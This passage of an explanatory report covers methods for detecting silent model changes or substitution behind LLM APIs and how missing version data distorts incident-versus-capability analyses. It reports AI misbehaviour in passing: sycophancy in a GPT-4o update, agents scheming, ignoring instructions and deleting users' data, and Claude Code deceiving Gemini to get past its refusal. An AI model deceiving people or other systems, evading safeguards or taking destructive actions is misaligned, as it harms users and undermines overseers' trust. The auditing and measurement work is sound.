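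In simulations, Gao and colleagues used sets of 250 replies, an average of 10 to each of 25 prompts. They tried to detect quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but it was much less likely to detect a mild form of quantization. It detected every swap between models from different families, but only about 75% of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

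They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. For one Llama model, the replies from Perplexity's version differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

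This was possible because anyone can download Llama's weights and run them for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-4o, so a tester has to compare its replies with earlier ones from the same endpoint. The same statistic works for other outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools that an AI agent chooses.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

To date a change, a tester has to repeat the test often, which makes 250 long replies expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper signal. Along with the text, some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record these log-probabilities.

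A token's log probability varies slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process several people's requests together. Log-probability tracking therefore averages each token's log probability over many requests, then calculates the mean distance that these averages have moved. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −1.1, the statistic is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. Shuffling the "earlier" and "later" labels on the requests shows whether chance could explain a difference that large. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

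Over more than four months, the researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. This is useful evidence that OpenAI's dated snapshots stay fixed.

No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Most of the 37 suspected changes are probably real, because the researchers counted only very large jumps, but at least one was probably a superficial change in how the endpoint displayed tokens.

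Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed B3IT, a method that needs only text. It looks for prompts that the model is almost equally likely to answer with either of two first words, even with randomness set to its minimum. A tiny change in the weights can make one of those words clearly more likely, so an endpoint that used to alternate between "The" and "A" might start to return "The" every time.

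B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Such independent confirmation that these tests find real changes is rare.

The table compares the three methods. The costs are for testing one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

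| Method | What the endpoint must return | Yearly cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first two rows come from the log-probability study and the third from the B3IT paper. Both studies made small artificial changes to open models, but not exactly the same ones, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. Model Equality Testing did badly here partly because many of the changes were tiny, and it detects larger ones better.

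### Checking for a substituted model

Other researchers ask whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Resellers can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask an endpoint to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The researchers send five such prompts 50 times each, then compare the choices with 1,000 stored replies per prompt from a trusted source, usually the official API. They tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four they studied in most detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

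These are the best current results for detecting a complete swap. In simulations, the method also identified the substitute almost perfectly, but only from a list of 15 candidates whose replies the researchers had already stored. An unreleased version, such as one in a company's A/B test, would not be on such a list.

A provider is harder to catch if it substitutes another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. The tester runs the advertised model locally and scores how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method corrects for any overall shift and then counts the replies that still stand out.

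When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. On short replies, TokenRhythm compared it with Model Equality Testing and with a rank-based test, in which the advertised model scores each reply alongside 100 of its own to see where the reply ranks. After TokenRhythm adjusted both tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions.

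The test in *API-TAIL* performed worst in the case most relevant to silent updates, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. On longer replies, it detected the substitution 69% of the time with one provider's copy and 0% with the developer's own. A company that updates a product usually replaces a model with a closely related one, and during a gradual rollout or an A/B test only some users receive the new model. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude.

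Providers can also evade these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, mix replies from two models, or disclose less information. A strange prompt such as a lone "x" is easy to recognise. Providers can also block a test without meaning to. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which made one-token monitoring impossible there.

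### How many queries a rare behaviour takes

All these tests look for any difference in a model's replies. Someone concerned about harm usually has a narrower question, such as whether the model now gives dangerous advice more often.

Suppose a model gives such advice in 1% of replies to a set of test prompts, and an update raises this to 2%. Assume that a tester sends the same number of queries before and after the update, that the replies are independent, and that the tester always recognises dangerous advice. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The standard formula gives the number of queries needed in each period:

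(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The tester would need about 4,600 queries in total. With 250 queries in each period, the expected counts would be 2.5 and 5, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

| Rise in the behaviour | Queries needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
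| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A tester who already knew the earlier rate very precisely would need only about 980 new queries to notice the rise from 1% to 2%. But a daily test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold, which requires more queries.

The average user had HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for about four days in April 2025. To detect a rise in a failure's rate from 1% to 2% in that time, a tester would have needed to send almost 600 queries a day and have a sample of the same total size from before the update. Flattery was probably common enough to detect with far fewer queries. A rare failure, such as dangerous advice to someone in crisis, could have doubled without any outside tester noticing before OpenAI withdrew the version.

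### Causes, consumer apps and past dates

A test that detects a change can place it between two checks, which are an hour or a day apart in the studies above. It can't identify the cause, because new weights, a rewritten system prompt and a fault in the serving software can all alter the same replies.

Some methods are designed to ignore changes in settings, with mixed results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort. Miao and colleagues found that their audit flagged GPT-6 Sol every time they made a large change to its instructions, such as telling it to prefer the last option, even though the model was the same. This sensitivity is useful for detecting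 that a product changed, but it can cause errors in identifying the model version.

Changes are harder to detect in consumer apps. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and can't control how the model selects its words or read the company's logs. B3IT, for example, requires setting the model's randomness to its minimum, which ChatGPT users can't do. A tester's new account also lacks the memories that shape a long-term user's replies, and the company may have put the two accounts in different A/B test groups.

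Routing may be the most serious obstacle. ChatGPT has sent conversations with people in distress to different models from those that handle everyday questions. A tester who asks it to pick a colour 250 times could therefore learn nothing about the model that answers people in crisis. The test prompts would have to resemble the conversations that lead to harm, and replies to those are longer and harder to score.

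Finally, nobody can run these tests for a past date unless someone saved replies at the time. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and replies, so later researchers have a baseline for GPT-4 in March and June 2023. For the April 2025 update, press reports conflict on whether developers received HH through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. Anyone who had sent that alias a few fixed prompts every day that month and saved the replies could probably have settled the question. The GPT-4o series published in the log-probability study begin in June 2025, several weeks after OpenAI withdrew HH.

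## How does missing version information distort the link between failures and capability?

Missing version information can make the link between failures and capability look weaker or stronger than it is, or make a link appear where none exists. To avoid these errors, even researchers with a complete list of incidents and their exact dates would need to know which model versions were running and how much people used each one.

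### The rate researchers want to know

Researchers want to estimate *f*(*c*), the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure for a version with capability score *c*. If *f* rises with *c*, more capable versions fail more often for the same amount of use.

Incident records usually describe a whole product, so they lead to a different number:

product rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

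Each *r* is the incident rate of one configuration, and each *w* is that configuration's share of the product's conversations. The shares add up to 1. The product's incident rate can therefore rise because one of its configurations became more dangerous, or because people moved from a safer configuration to a riskier one.

The average capability score of the models in use would not be enough to recover *f*. Suppose the incident rate doubles with every 10 points, from 2 per million conversations at a score of 130 to 8 per million at 150. A product that divides its conversations equally between models with those two scores has an average score of 140 and a rate of 5 per million, but a single model with a score of 140 would have a rate of 4 per million. The two rates match only if *f* is linear, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not be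 linear in its index. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

The choice of exposure unit also affects the result. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. If a dot does several days' work after one conversation, its incident rate could be high per conversation but low per hour of work.

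### When most people stay on the old model

Suppose a chatbot runs on one model, which causes 2 incidents per million conversations. The company launches a more capable model, which causes 4 per million. Over the next month, people have 100 million conversations with the chatbot, 70% of them still with the old model.

| Model | Conversations | Incidents per million | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
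| Old | 70 million | 2 | 140 |
| New | 30 million | 4 | 120 |
| Whole product | 100 million | 2.6 | 260 |

An analyst who has only the product's name might credit all 260 incidents to the newest model. The rate would then appear to have risen from 2 to 2.6 per million, or 1.3 times, when the new model's rate is really twice the old one's. If *s* is the new model's share of conversations and *R* is the true ratio between the two rates, the analyst will see:

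apparent ratio = 1 + *s*(*R* − 1)

If the new model's share *s* is 0.3 and *R* is 2, the apparent ratio is 1.3. If the share later grows to 0.6 and then 0.9, the apparent ratio rises to 1.6 and then 1.9. The analyst might conclude that the new model is getting worse every month, although it hasn't changed.

The error goes the other way if the analyst knows how much people used the new model but not which incidents it caused. Dividing all 260 incidents by the new model's 30 million conversations gives 8.7 per million, more than four times the old rate.

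An analyst could instead keep only the records that name a model. This works if each model's incidents are equally likely to name it. If 20% do so for both models, the analyst has 28 incidents for the old model and 24 for the new one, and the new model's rate is still twice the old one's. But suppose journalists are more interested in the new model, so 30% of its incidents name it, compared with 10% for the old one. That leaves 14 incidents for the old model and 36 for the new one, and the new model's rate looks six times as high. The AI Incident Database could easily have this bias, since its records name a model only if a source did. Atherton and McGregor also warn that its counts for each system reflect current tagging practice and may change after a clean-up, so a model's count can grow without any new incidents.

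A shift in use can even hide an improvement. Suppose the new model starts with 10% of conversations, and the product's overall rate is 2.2 per million. Over the next year, the company cuts both models' rates by 10%, to 1.8 for the old model and 3.6 for the new one, while the new model's share grows to 80%. The product's rate still rises to 3.2.

Users don't move steadily from old models to new ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days for Plus subscribers, as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported. The share of conversations on the old model therefore fell sharply and then partly recovered. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT, users who had selected "Latest" moved to it, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models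 and limits*.

### When something else changes at launch

Now suppose capability has no effect on incidents. With the same system prompt, the old and new models would each cause 2 incidents per million conversations. But the company writes a new prompt for the new model, and that prompt would double either model's incident rate.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 per million | 4 per million |
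| New model | 2 per million | 4 per million |

The public gets only two of these four combinations, the old model with the old prompt and the new model with the new prompt. If 70% of the 100 million conversations stay on the old model, the total is 260 incidents, the same as when the new model itself was more dangerous. Nobody could use the total to tell the two situations apart.

Identifying the model version in every incident would not help here. The analyst would correctly find 2 incidents per million for the old model and 4 for the new one, but would wrongly attribute the difference to capability. Finding the real cause would require testing one of the two missing combinations of model and prompt, such as by giving a small group of users the new model with the old prompt.

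Launches often involve this many changes. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone signed in to ChatGPT, introduced automatic switching between models, and let users choose from four new personalities. By 3 October it had also made GPT-5's default personality warmer, added parental controls with extra protections for teenagers, and changed which model answered people in distress. If incidents became more or less common between July and October, any of these changes could have contributed.

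How people use a product can change too. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, and encouraged users to connect their medical records. More conversations about illness would probably mean more incidents per million conversations, even with the same model and prompt.

It isn't always clear whether a change in how people use a model should count as an effect of its capability. People may trust a more capable model with more serious tasks, where mistakes do more damage. Someone studying how a launch affects the public should include those incidents. An engineer who wants to know whether the new model handles the same conversation less safely should exclude them by comparing the models on similar conversations. Both questions are reasonable, and a new model could cause more harm to the public even if it handles similar conversations more safely.

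### The range of models inside ChatGPT

Crediting incidents to the wrong model matters more when a product's models differ in capability, as ChatGPT's did. The table lists seven models that were available in ChatGPT in October 2025, according to OpenAI's release notes, with their scores from Epoch AI's index as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Capability score | Who could use it in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
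| GPT-4o | 129.4 (November 2024 snapshot) | All paying users |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | Paying users who turned on additional models |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | Pro subscribers |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | Paying users who turned on additional models |
| o3 | 147.1 | Paying users who turned on additional models |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Everyone signed in |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | Pro and Team subscribers |

Pro and Team subscribers could choose both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Pro, whose scores are 21 points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Each score is uncertain by a few points, but the models' 90% intervals are far apart.

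Confusing GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro would hardly affect an analysis of capability, because their scores differ by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. But confusing either model with GPT-4o would put an incident at nearly the opposite end of the range.

A more specific name may not narrow the range much. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, a score of 143.6, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5 and 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A record that lists only "GPT-5.5" could refer to models whose scores differ by as much as 18 points.

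The range shows how large a mistake can be, but the mistake's effect on the product's average score depends on how many people use each model. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If those users had as many conversations as the average user, replacing their GPT-4o score with GPT-5's would change ChatGPT's average by only about 0.02 points.

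GPT-4o could still account for a noticeable number of incidents. In September 2025 OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users, and 0.1% of them is about 700,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model in August 2025 after some subscribers said they preferred its "conversational style and warmth", so the people who stayed with it may have had more personal conversations than other users. If GPT-4o had a high incident rate in January 2026, part of the reason could be who was still using it.

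Most users lost access to GPT-4o when it was retired in February 2026, but OpenAI kept it available until 3 April in custom GPTs (chatbots that customers set up inside ChatGPT) for Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts. An incident at a company or university that March could therefore still have involved GPT-4o.

### What a capability score leaves out

An analyst who identifies the correct model may still have no suitable score for it. Epoch AI's list includes three GPT-4o snapshots, from May, August and November 2024, with scores of 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4. Each score has a 90% interval more than 6 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish between the snapshots. The list has no score for the March 2025 version or for HH, so the April 2025 update was a clear failure, but its effect on capability is unknown.

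The tested configuration can also differ from the one people used. For GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI lists an API snapshot dated 6 October 2025, tested at high reasoning effort. ChatGPT subscribers had been using GPT-5 Pro since August, so some may have had an earlier version.

Ordinary reasoning models in ChatGPT often run with less effort than the versions in tests. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI changed the default thinking time for GPT-5 Thinking to "Standard", which is shorter than "Extended", the previous default for Plus subscribers. Yet Epoch AI lists a single score for each model, whatever the effort. GPT-5.5 has the same score at low and extra-high effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the same score with no thinking as with up to 120,000 tokens of it. If OpenAI halved a model's thinking time, ChatGPT would probably do worse on hard problems, but the score an analyst uses would stay the same.

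Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can inflate their models' scores on the index by optimising for particular benchmarks. It also recalculates every score as new results arrive. GPT-5 Pro has a score of 150.5 in one of its tables and 150.3 in another, and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 and 162.5. These revisions are small compared with the 21 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Pro, but comparisons between models with similar scores should use a single table.

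### Why the textbook correction fails

Statisticians have a standard result for what happens when the explanatory variable, here the capability score, contains random errors. If an analyst fits a straight line to incident rates and capability scores, then with enough data:

estimated slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of the true scores, and *E* is the variance of the errors. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures spread. The fraction is between 0 and 1, so random errors flatten the line without reversing its direction, which statisticians call attenuation.

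The seven scores in the table above have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which makes *V* about 64. If the errors had a standard deviation of 4, *E* would be 16 and the fraction would be 64/80, or 0.8. A true increase of 0.10 incidents per million for each point of capability would appear as 0.08. An analyst who knew both variances could divide 0.08 by 0.8 to recover the true increase.

The formula requires a straight-line relationship and errors that are unrelated to the true score or to anything else that affects the incident rate. In this simple form, it also assumes that capability is the only explanatory variable. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores may come close to meeting these conditions. GPT-4o's interval implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, which would reduce the slope by only about 6%.

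Giving every incident the score of the newest flagship model often makes the score too high, and never too low as long as the flagship is the most capable model available. The error is largest when few people use the flagship and shrinks as they switch to it. Because the error changes along with the product's real capability, it can distort the slope of the line relating failures to capability. A constant error would only shift that line sideways.

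This can make the estimated slope too steep, which cannot happen under the attenuation formula. Suppose the true increase is 0.10 incidents per million for each capability point. In one month the flagship scores 150, but the average across all conversations is 135. Six months later the flagship scores 155, and the average is 150 because the company has retired its old models. The average has risen by 15 points and the incident rate by 1.5 per million. An analyst who uses the flagship's scores sees an increase of only 5 points and calculates 0.30 per point, three times the true figure. If users had instead stayed on their old models and the average had risen by 1 point, the analyst would have calculated 0.02 per point, a fifth of the true figure.

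Something like the steeper case probably happened when OpenAI launched GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 150.0, only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, ChatGPT's flagship in July 2025. But before the launch, only 7% of Plus users and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model such as o3-pro on a given day, according to Sam Altman's figures (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the rest were probably using GPT-4o, which scored about 129.

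Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much more capable free users' model became when GPT-5 launched. Even after the launch, only 7% of free users used reasoning each day, and Epoch AI has no separate score for the faster GPT-5 model that answered most of the others. If that model would have scored 140, a typical free user's model improved by about 11 points, more than four times as much as the flagship did. An analyst using flagship scores would then have overstated the effect of each point of capability on failures by a factor of more than four.

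Using the most recently released model instead of the flagship could be worse. GPT-5.5 Instant came out 12 days after GPT-5.5 and scores 15 points lower. An analyst who always chose the latest release would record a sharp drop in ChatGPT's capability in May 2026. If incidents happened to rise slightly that month, less capable models would appear more dangerous.

The formula also fails when an update changes several things at once. In the example with the new prompt, capability has no effect on incidents. If the new model scores 10 points higher, the analyst finds 2 extra incidents per million, or 0.20 per point, but the prompt caused all of them. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for attenuation would raise the estimate to 0.25, further from the true value of zero.

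### Whether more incidents would solve the problem

With enough incidents, mistakes caused by chance variation in the incident count average out. In the example where 70% of conversations stay on the old model, the table shows how precisely an analyst could estimate the product's rate, assuming incidents happen independently.

| Conversations | Incidents | 95% interval for the rate per million |
|---|---|---|
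| 100 million | 260 | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| 1 billion | 2,600 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| 10 billion | 26,000 | 2.57 to 2.63 |

The new model's true rate is 4 per million, which is outside all three intervals. More data wouldn't fix this, because the analyst is treating the product's rate as the new model's rate. With 26,000 incidents, the analyst would have a better estimate of the product's rate but would be more confident in the wrong rate for the new model.

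Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose only 5% of 100 million conversations are with the new model, which causes 20 incidents while the old model causes 190. An editor guesses which model caused each incident and gets 20% of each group wrong. This moves 38 of the old model's incidents to the new model but only 4 in the other direction. The new model now appears to have caused 54 incidents in 5 million conversations, and its rate looks 6.6 times as high as the old model's instead of twice as high. With a hundred times as many conversations, the ratio would still be 6.6. Rarely used models, such as GPT-4o in its last months in ChatGPT, are the most vulnerable to this error.

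Combining data from many launches or companies would help only if the overestimates balanced the underestimates, and there is little reason to expect that. Analysts who attribute a product's whole failure rate to a riskier new model will underestimate the difference between the two models whenever some users stay on the old one, so the average over a hundred such launches would still be too low.

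Information about use helps much more. If the analyst in the original example learned that the new model handled 30% of conversations, they could rearrange the equation to recover the true ratio, 1 + (1.3 − 1)/0.3 = 2. If they knew only that its share was between 20% and 40%, they could still place the ratio between 1.75 and 2.5, assuming the old model's rate had stayed the same. They would still need to know what else had changed at launch before attributing the difference to capability.

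## What can existing records still show about failures and capability?

Existing records can show that particular kinds of failure happen in ordinary use, and that people report more of them each year. They can't show whether more capable models fail more often for the same amount of use, because none of the main published series links incidents to both model versions and usage.

### The published series

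The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the best-known yearly count of AI incidents and takes its totals from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor counts events reported in the news. MIT's tracker adds ratings to the AI Incident Database's records, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports tests of the methods used. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted reports on X of AI systems misbehaving in *Scheming in the wild*.

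| Series | Unit | Recent figures | Model versions | What it claims about capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | An incident record that editors have approved | 362 in 2025 | No version field | Incidents are rising while responsible AI lags behind capability |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles about one event | 435 in January 2026; six-month average of 326 | Usually only a product name | Tracks media coverage, not failure rates |
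| MIT tracker | An AI Incident Database record with added ratings | No separate total | No version field | Tracks types and severity of harm |
| *Scheming in the wild* | A distinct event in posts on X | 698 from October 2025 to March 2026 | Product names, and occasionally a model | More capable models are one possible reason for the rise |

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The total rose another 55% in 2025. The summary page for Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists this rise under the claim that responsible AI "is not keeping pace with AI capability". The page doesn't test whether capability caused the rise, and yearly totals couldn't show that, because capability, the number of users and media attention all grew over the same period.

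A survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey gives a more mixed picture. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey has a known number of respondents, unlike the database, but it doesn't measure how much each organisation used AI.

The database's totals also depend on when editors add records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, some of them for older events. Incident numbers then rose from 1470 to 1697 by 21 September (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). The monthly average increased from about 36 to about 48, but editors may have been working through a backlog.

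The OECD's monitor finds events through a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A monthly average of 326 events would come to about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. But one entry can cover anything from a single accident to a whole study. The monitor has one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for all the nearly 700 cases in *Scheming in the wild*. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider it an unresolved question how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments.

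The OECD notes on the monitor's main page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a crude correction for growing interest in AI, because it could fall while failures became more common if the number of articles about AI grew even faster.

The severity ratings in MIT's tracker are uncertain. When two experts rated the same 10 incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tracker relies on a language model for its ratings, so its results can also change with that model's version. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own classifications 94% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. MIT plans to reclassify every record when it changes models, which should prevent a false jump between old and new records.

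### Misbehaving agents on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a user's instructions. They collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, leaving 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted someone's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

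The monthly incident count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so more talk about AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may have been using more agents. If three times as many were running by March, incidents could have tripled without any model becoming more dangerous. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible explanations, and don't choose between them.

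Later figures make a simple link with capability harder to defend. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this work, recorded 306 incidents in July 2026 and 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The monitor's entry for this rise is the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). However, the July total wasn't a record if the observatory still counts in the same way:

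| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

Reported incidents would then have fallen by almost half between early spring and June, even though OpenAI released the more capable GPT-5.5 during that period. Capability may still have affected the number of reports, but something else must have had a large effect. Reporting habits are a plausible explanation, since software developers posted most of this year's cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

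The count is also sensitive to the scoring. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. A scorer that gave every post one point less would have left about 182. The researchers used the same scoring model throughout the five months, so a change in scoring doesn't explain the rise, but a future change of scoring model could easily create one.

The study rarely identifies the model involved. Only two of the 26 distinct examples in its table of behaviours give a model's name and number: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its software merged similar reports up to 60 days apart if they involved the same product and type of action. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so the software could have merged similar failures by different models into one incident. The researchers found and separated one wrongly merged group by hand: six unrelated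 cases of Claude deleting data between December and March.

### When a product count is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which weights a product was running. A regulator deciding whether ChatGPT needs stronger protections for teenagers wants to know how many teenagers it harms. That count should reflect the effects of system prompts, routing and safeguards. If OpenAI sends people in distress to a safer model and fewer come to harm, the count should fall, even if the riskier model hasn't changed.

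For this purpose, the count shouldn't be adjusted for exposure either. If twice as many people are harmed because twice as many use the product, the public has suffered twice the harm.

Product counts can also help set priorities. TIME reported that MIT's records, sorted by type of risk, show incidents rising faster in some areas than in others. Records can also show that a behaviour occurs even when they don't identify the model version. *Scheming in the wild* describes a case in which Claude Code, asked to transcribe a video, got around a refusal from Google's Gemini by falsely claiming the task was to help people with hearing impairments. If the transcript is authentic, this one case shows that such behaviour can happen outside a test.

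The argument for product counts is sound, but it assumes that the share of harm that gets recorded stays roughly constant. Public databases don't meet that condition well because their totals vary with news coverage and editors' time. They are better evidence that a type of harm exists than of how fast it is growing.

### When a forecaster needs the version

Someone predicting how the next model will fail needs to know which incidents came from each earlier model. In the earlier example, a chatbot had 260 incidents a month while 70% of its conversations stayed on the safer old model. If the company retires that model and all 100 million conversations move to the new one, which causes 4 incidents per million, the monthly total will rise to 400. Someone who had only the product's combined incident history would have predicted 260 again.

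The forecaster also needs to know why each model failed, because greater capability may reduce some kinds of failure and increase others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the most severe cases they found, such as deleted databases, might have happened because models misunderstood instructions or failed to foresee consequences. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, but their deliberate deception could become more common or more effective. A combined total could therefore stay flat while mistakes fell and deception rose.

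Forecasters have a stronger case for getting version information than regulators who only want to track total harm. Until forecasters get it, they can try four methods that work with incomplete version labels.

### Using only incidents with a known version

The simplest method is to compare only the labelled incidents, which works only if every model's incidents are equally likely to have a label.

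Selective disclosure weakens this evidence because a company has more reason to identify a version it has retired than one it is still selling. When Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI, for instance, the company volunteered that his conversations had involved an earlier version. Disclosures like this would make old models look worse and could hide a real increase in failures with capability. Journalists may prefer to cover the newest model, which would have the opposite effect, but nobody can tell from the labelled incidents alone whether the two biases cancel out or which is larger.

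This method is therefore best for studying how particular models fail. It is a poor basis for comparing how often they do.

### Comparing the periods before and after a dated change

If the date of an update is known, an analyst can compare incidents before and after it even if no report identifies the model version. In the Grok episode of July 2025, the behaviour was unmistakable and xAI said the faulty code ran for only 16 hours. This timing is good evidence that an update caused the behaviour. But Stanford HAI presents the whole episode as one incident, so the count of such incidents went from zero to one and back to zero, which gives no useful estimate of a rate.

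A version can also be in use too briefly to accumulate many recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for 2025, about one a day across all AI systems. The average user had HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for four days. At that rate, even if every incident had involved ChatGPT, there would have been only about four in that time.

If HH doubled the rate, the expected number of incidents would be eight. Assuming incidents happen independently and the analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst would need at least nine to conclude that the rate rose. The chance of seeing that many would be only 41%. If ChatGPT accounted for a tenth of the database's incidents, the chance of detecting the doubling would be about 5%.

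A longer window would contain more incidents but also more changes. *Scheming in the wild* covers five months in which new models came out from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as did OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing the updated product with products that didn't change. If reports about the unchanged products also rise by 20%, the update probably didn't cause that part of the increase in reports about the updated one. This doesn't correct for publicity about the updated product, which can be considerable after a faulty update.

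### Grouping by model generation

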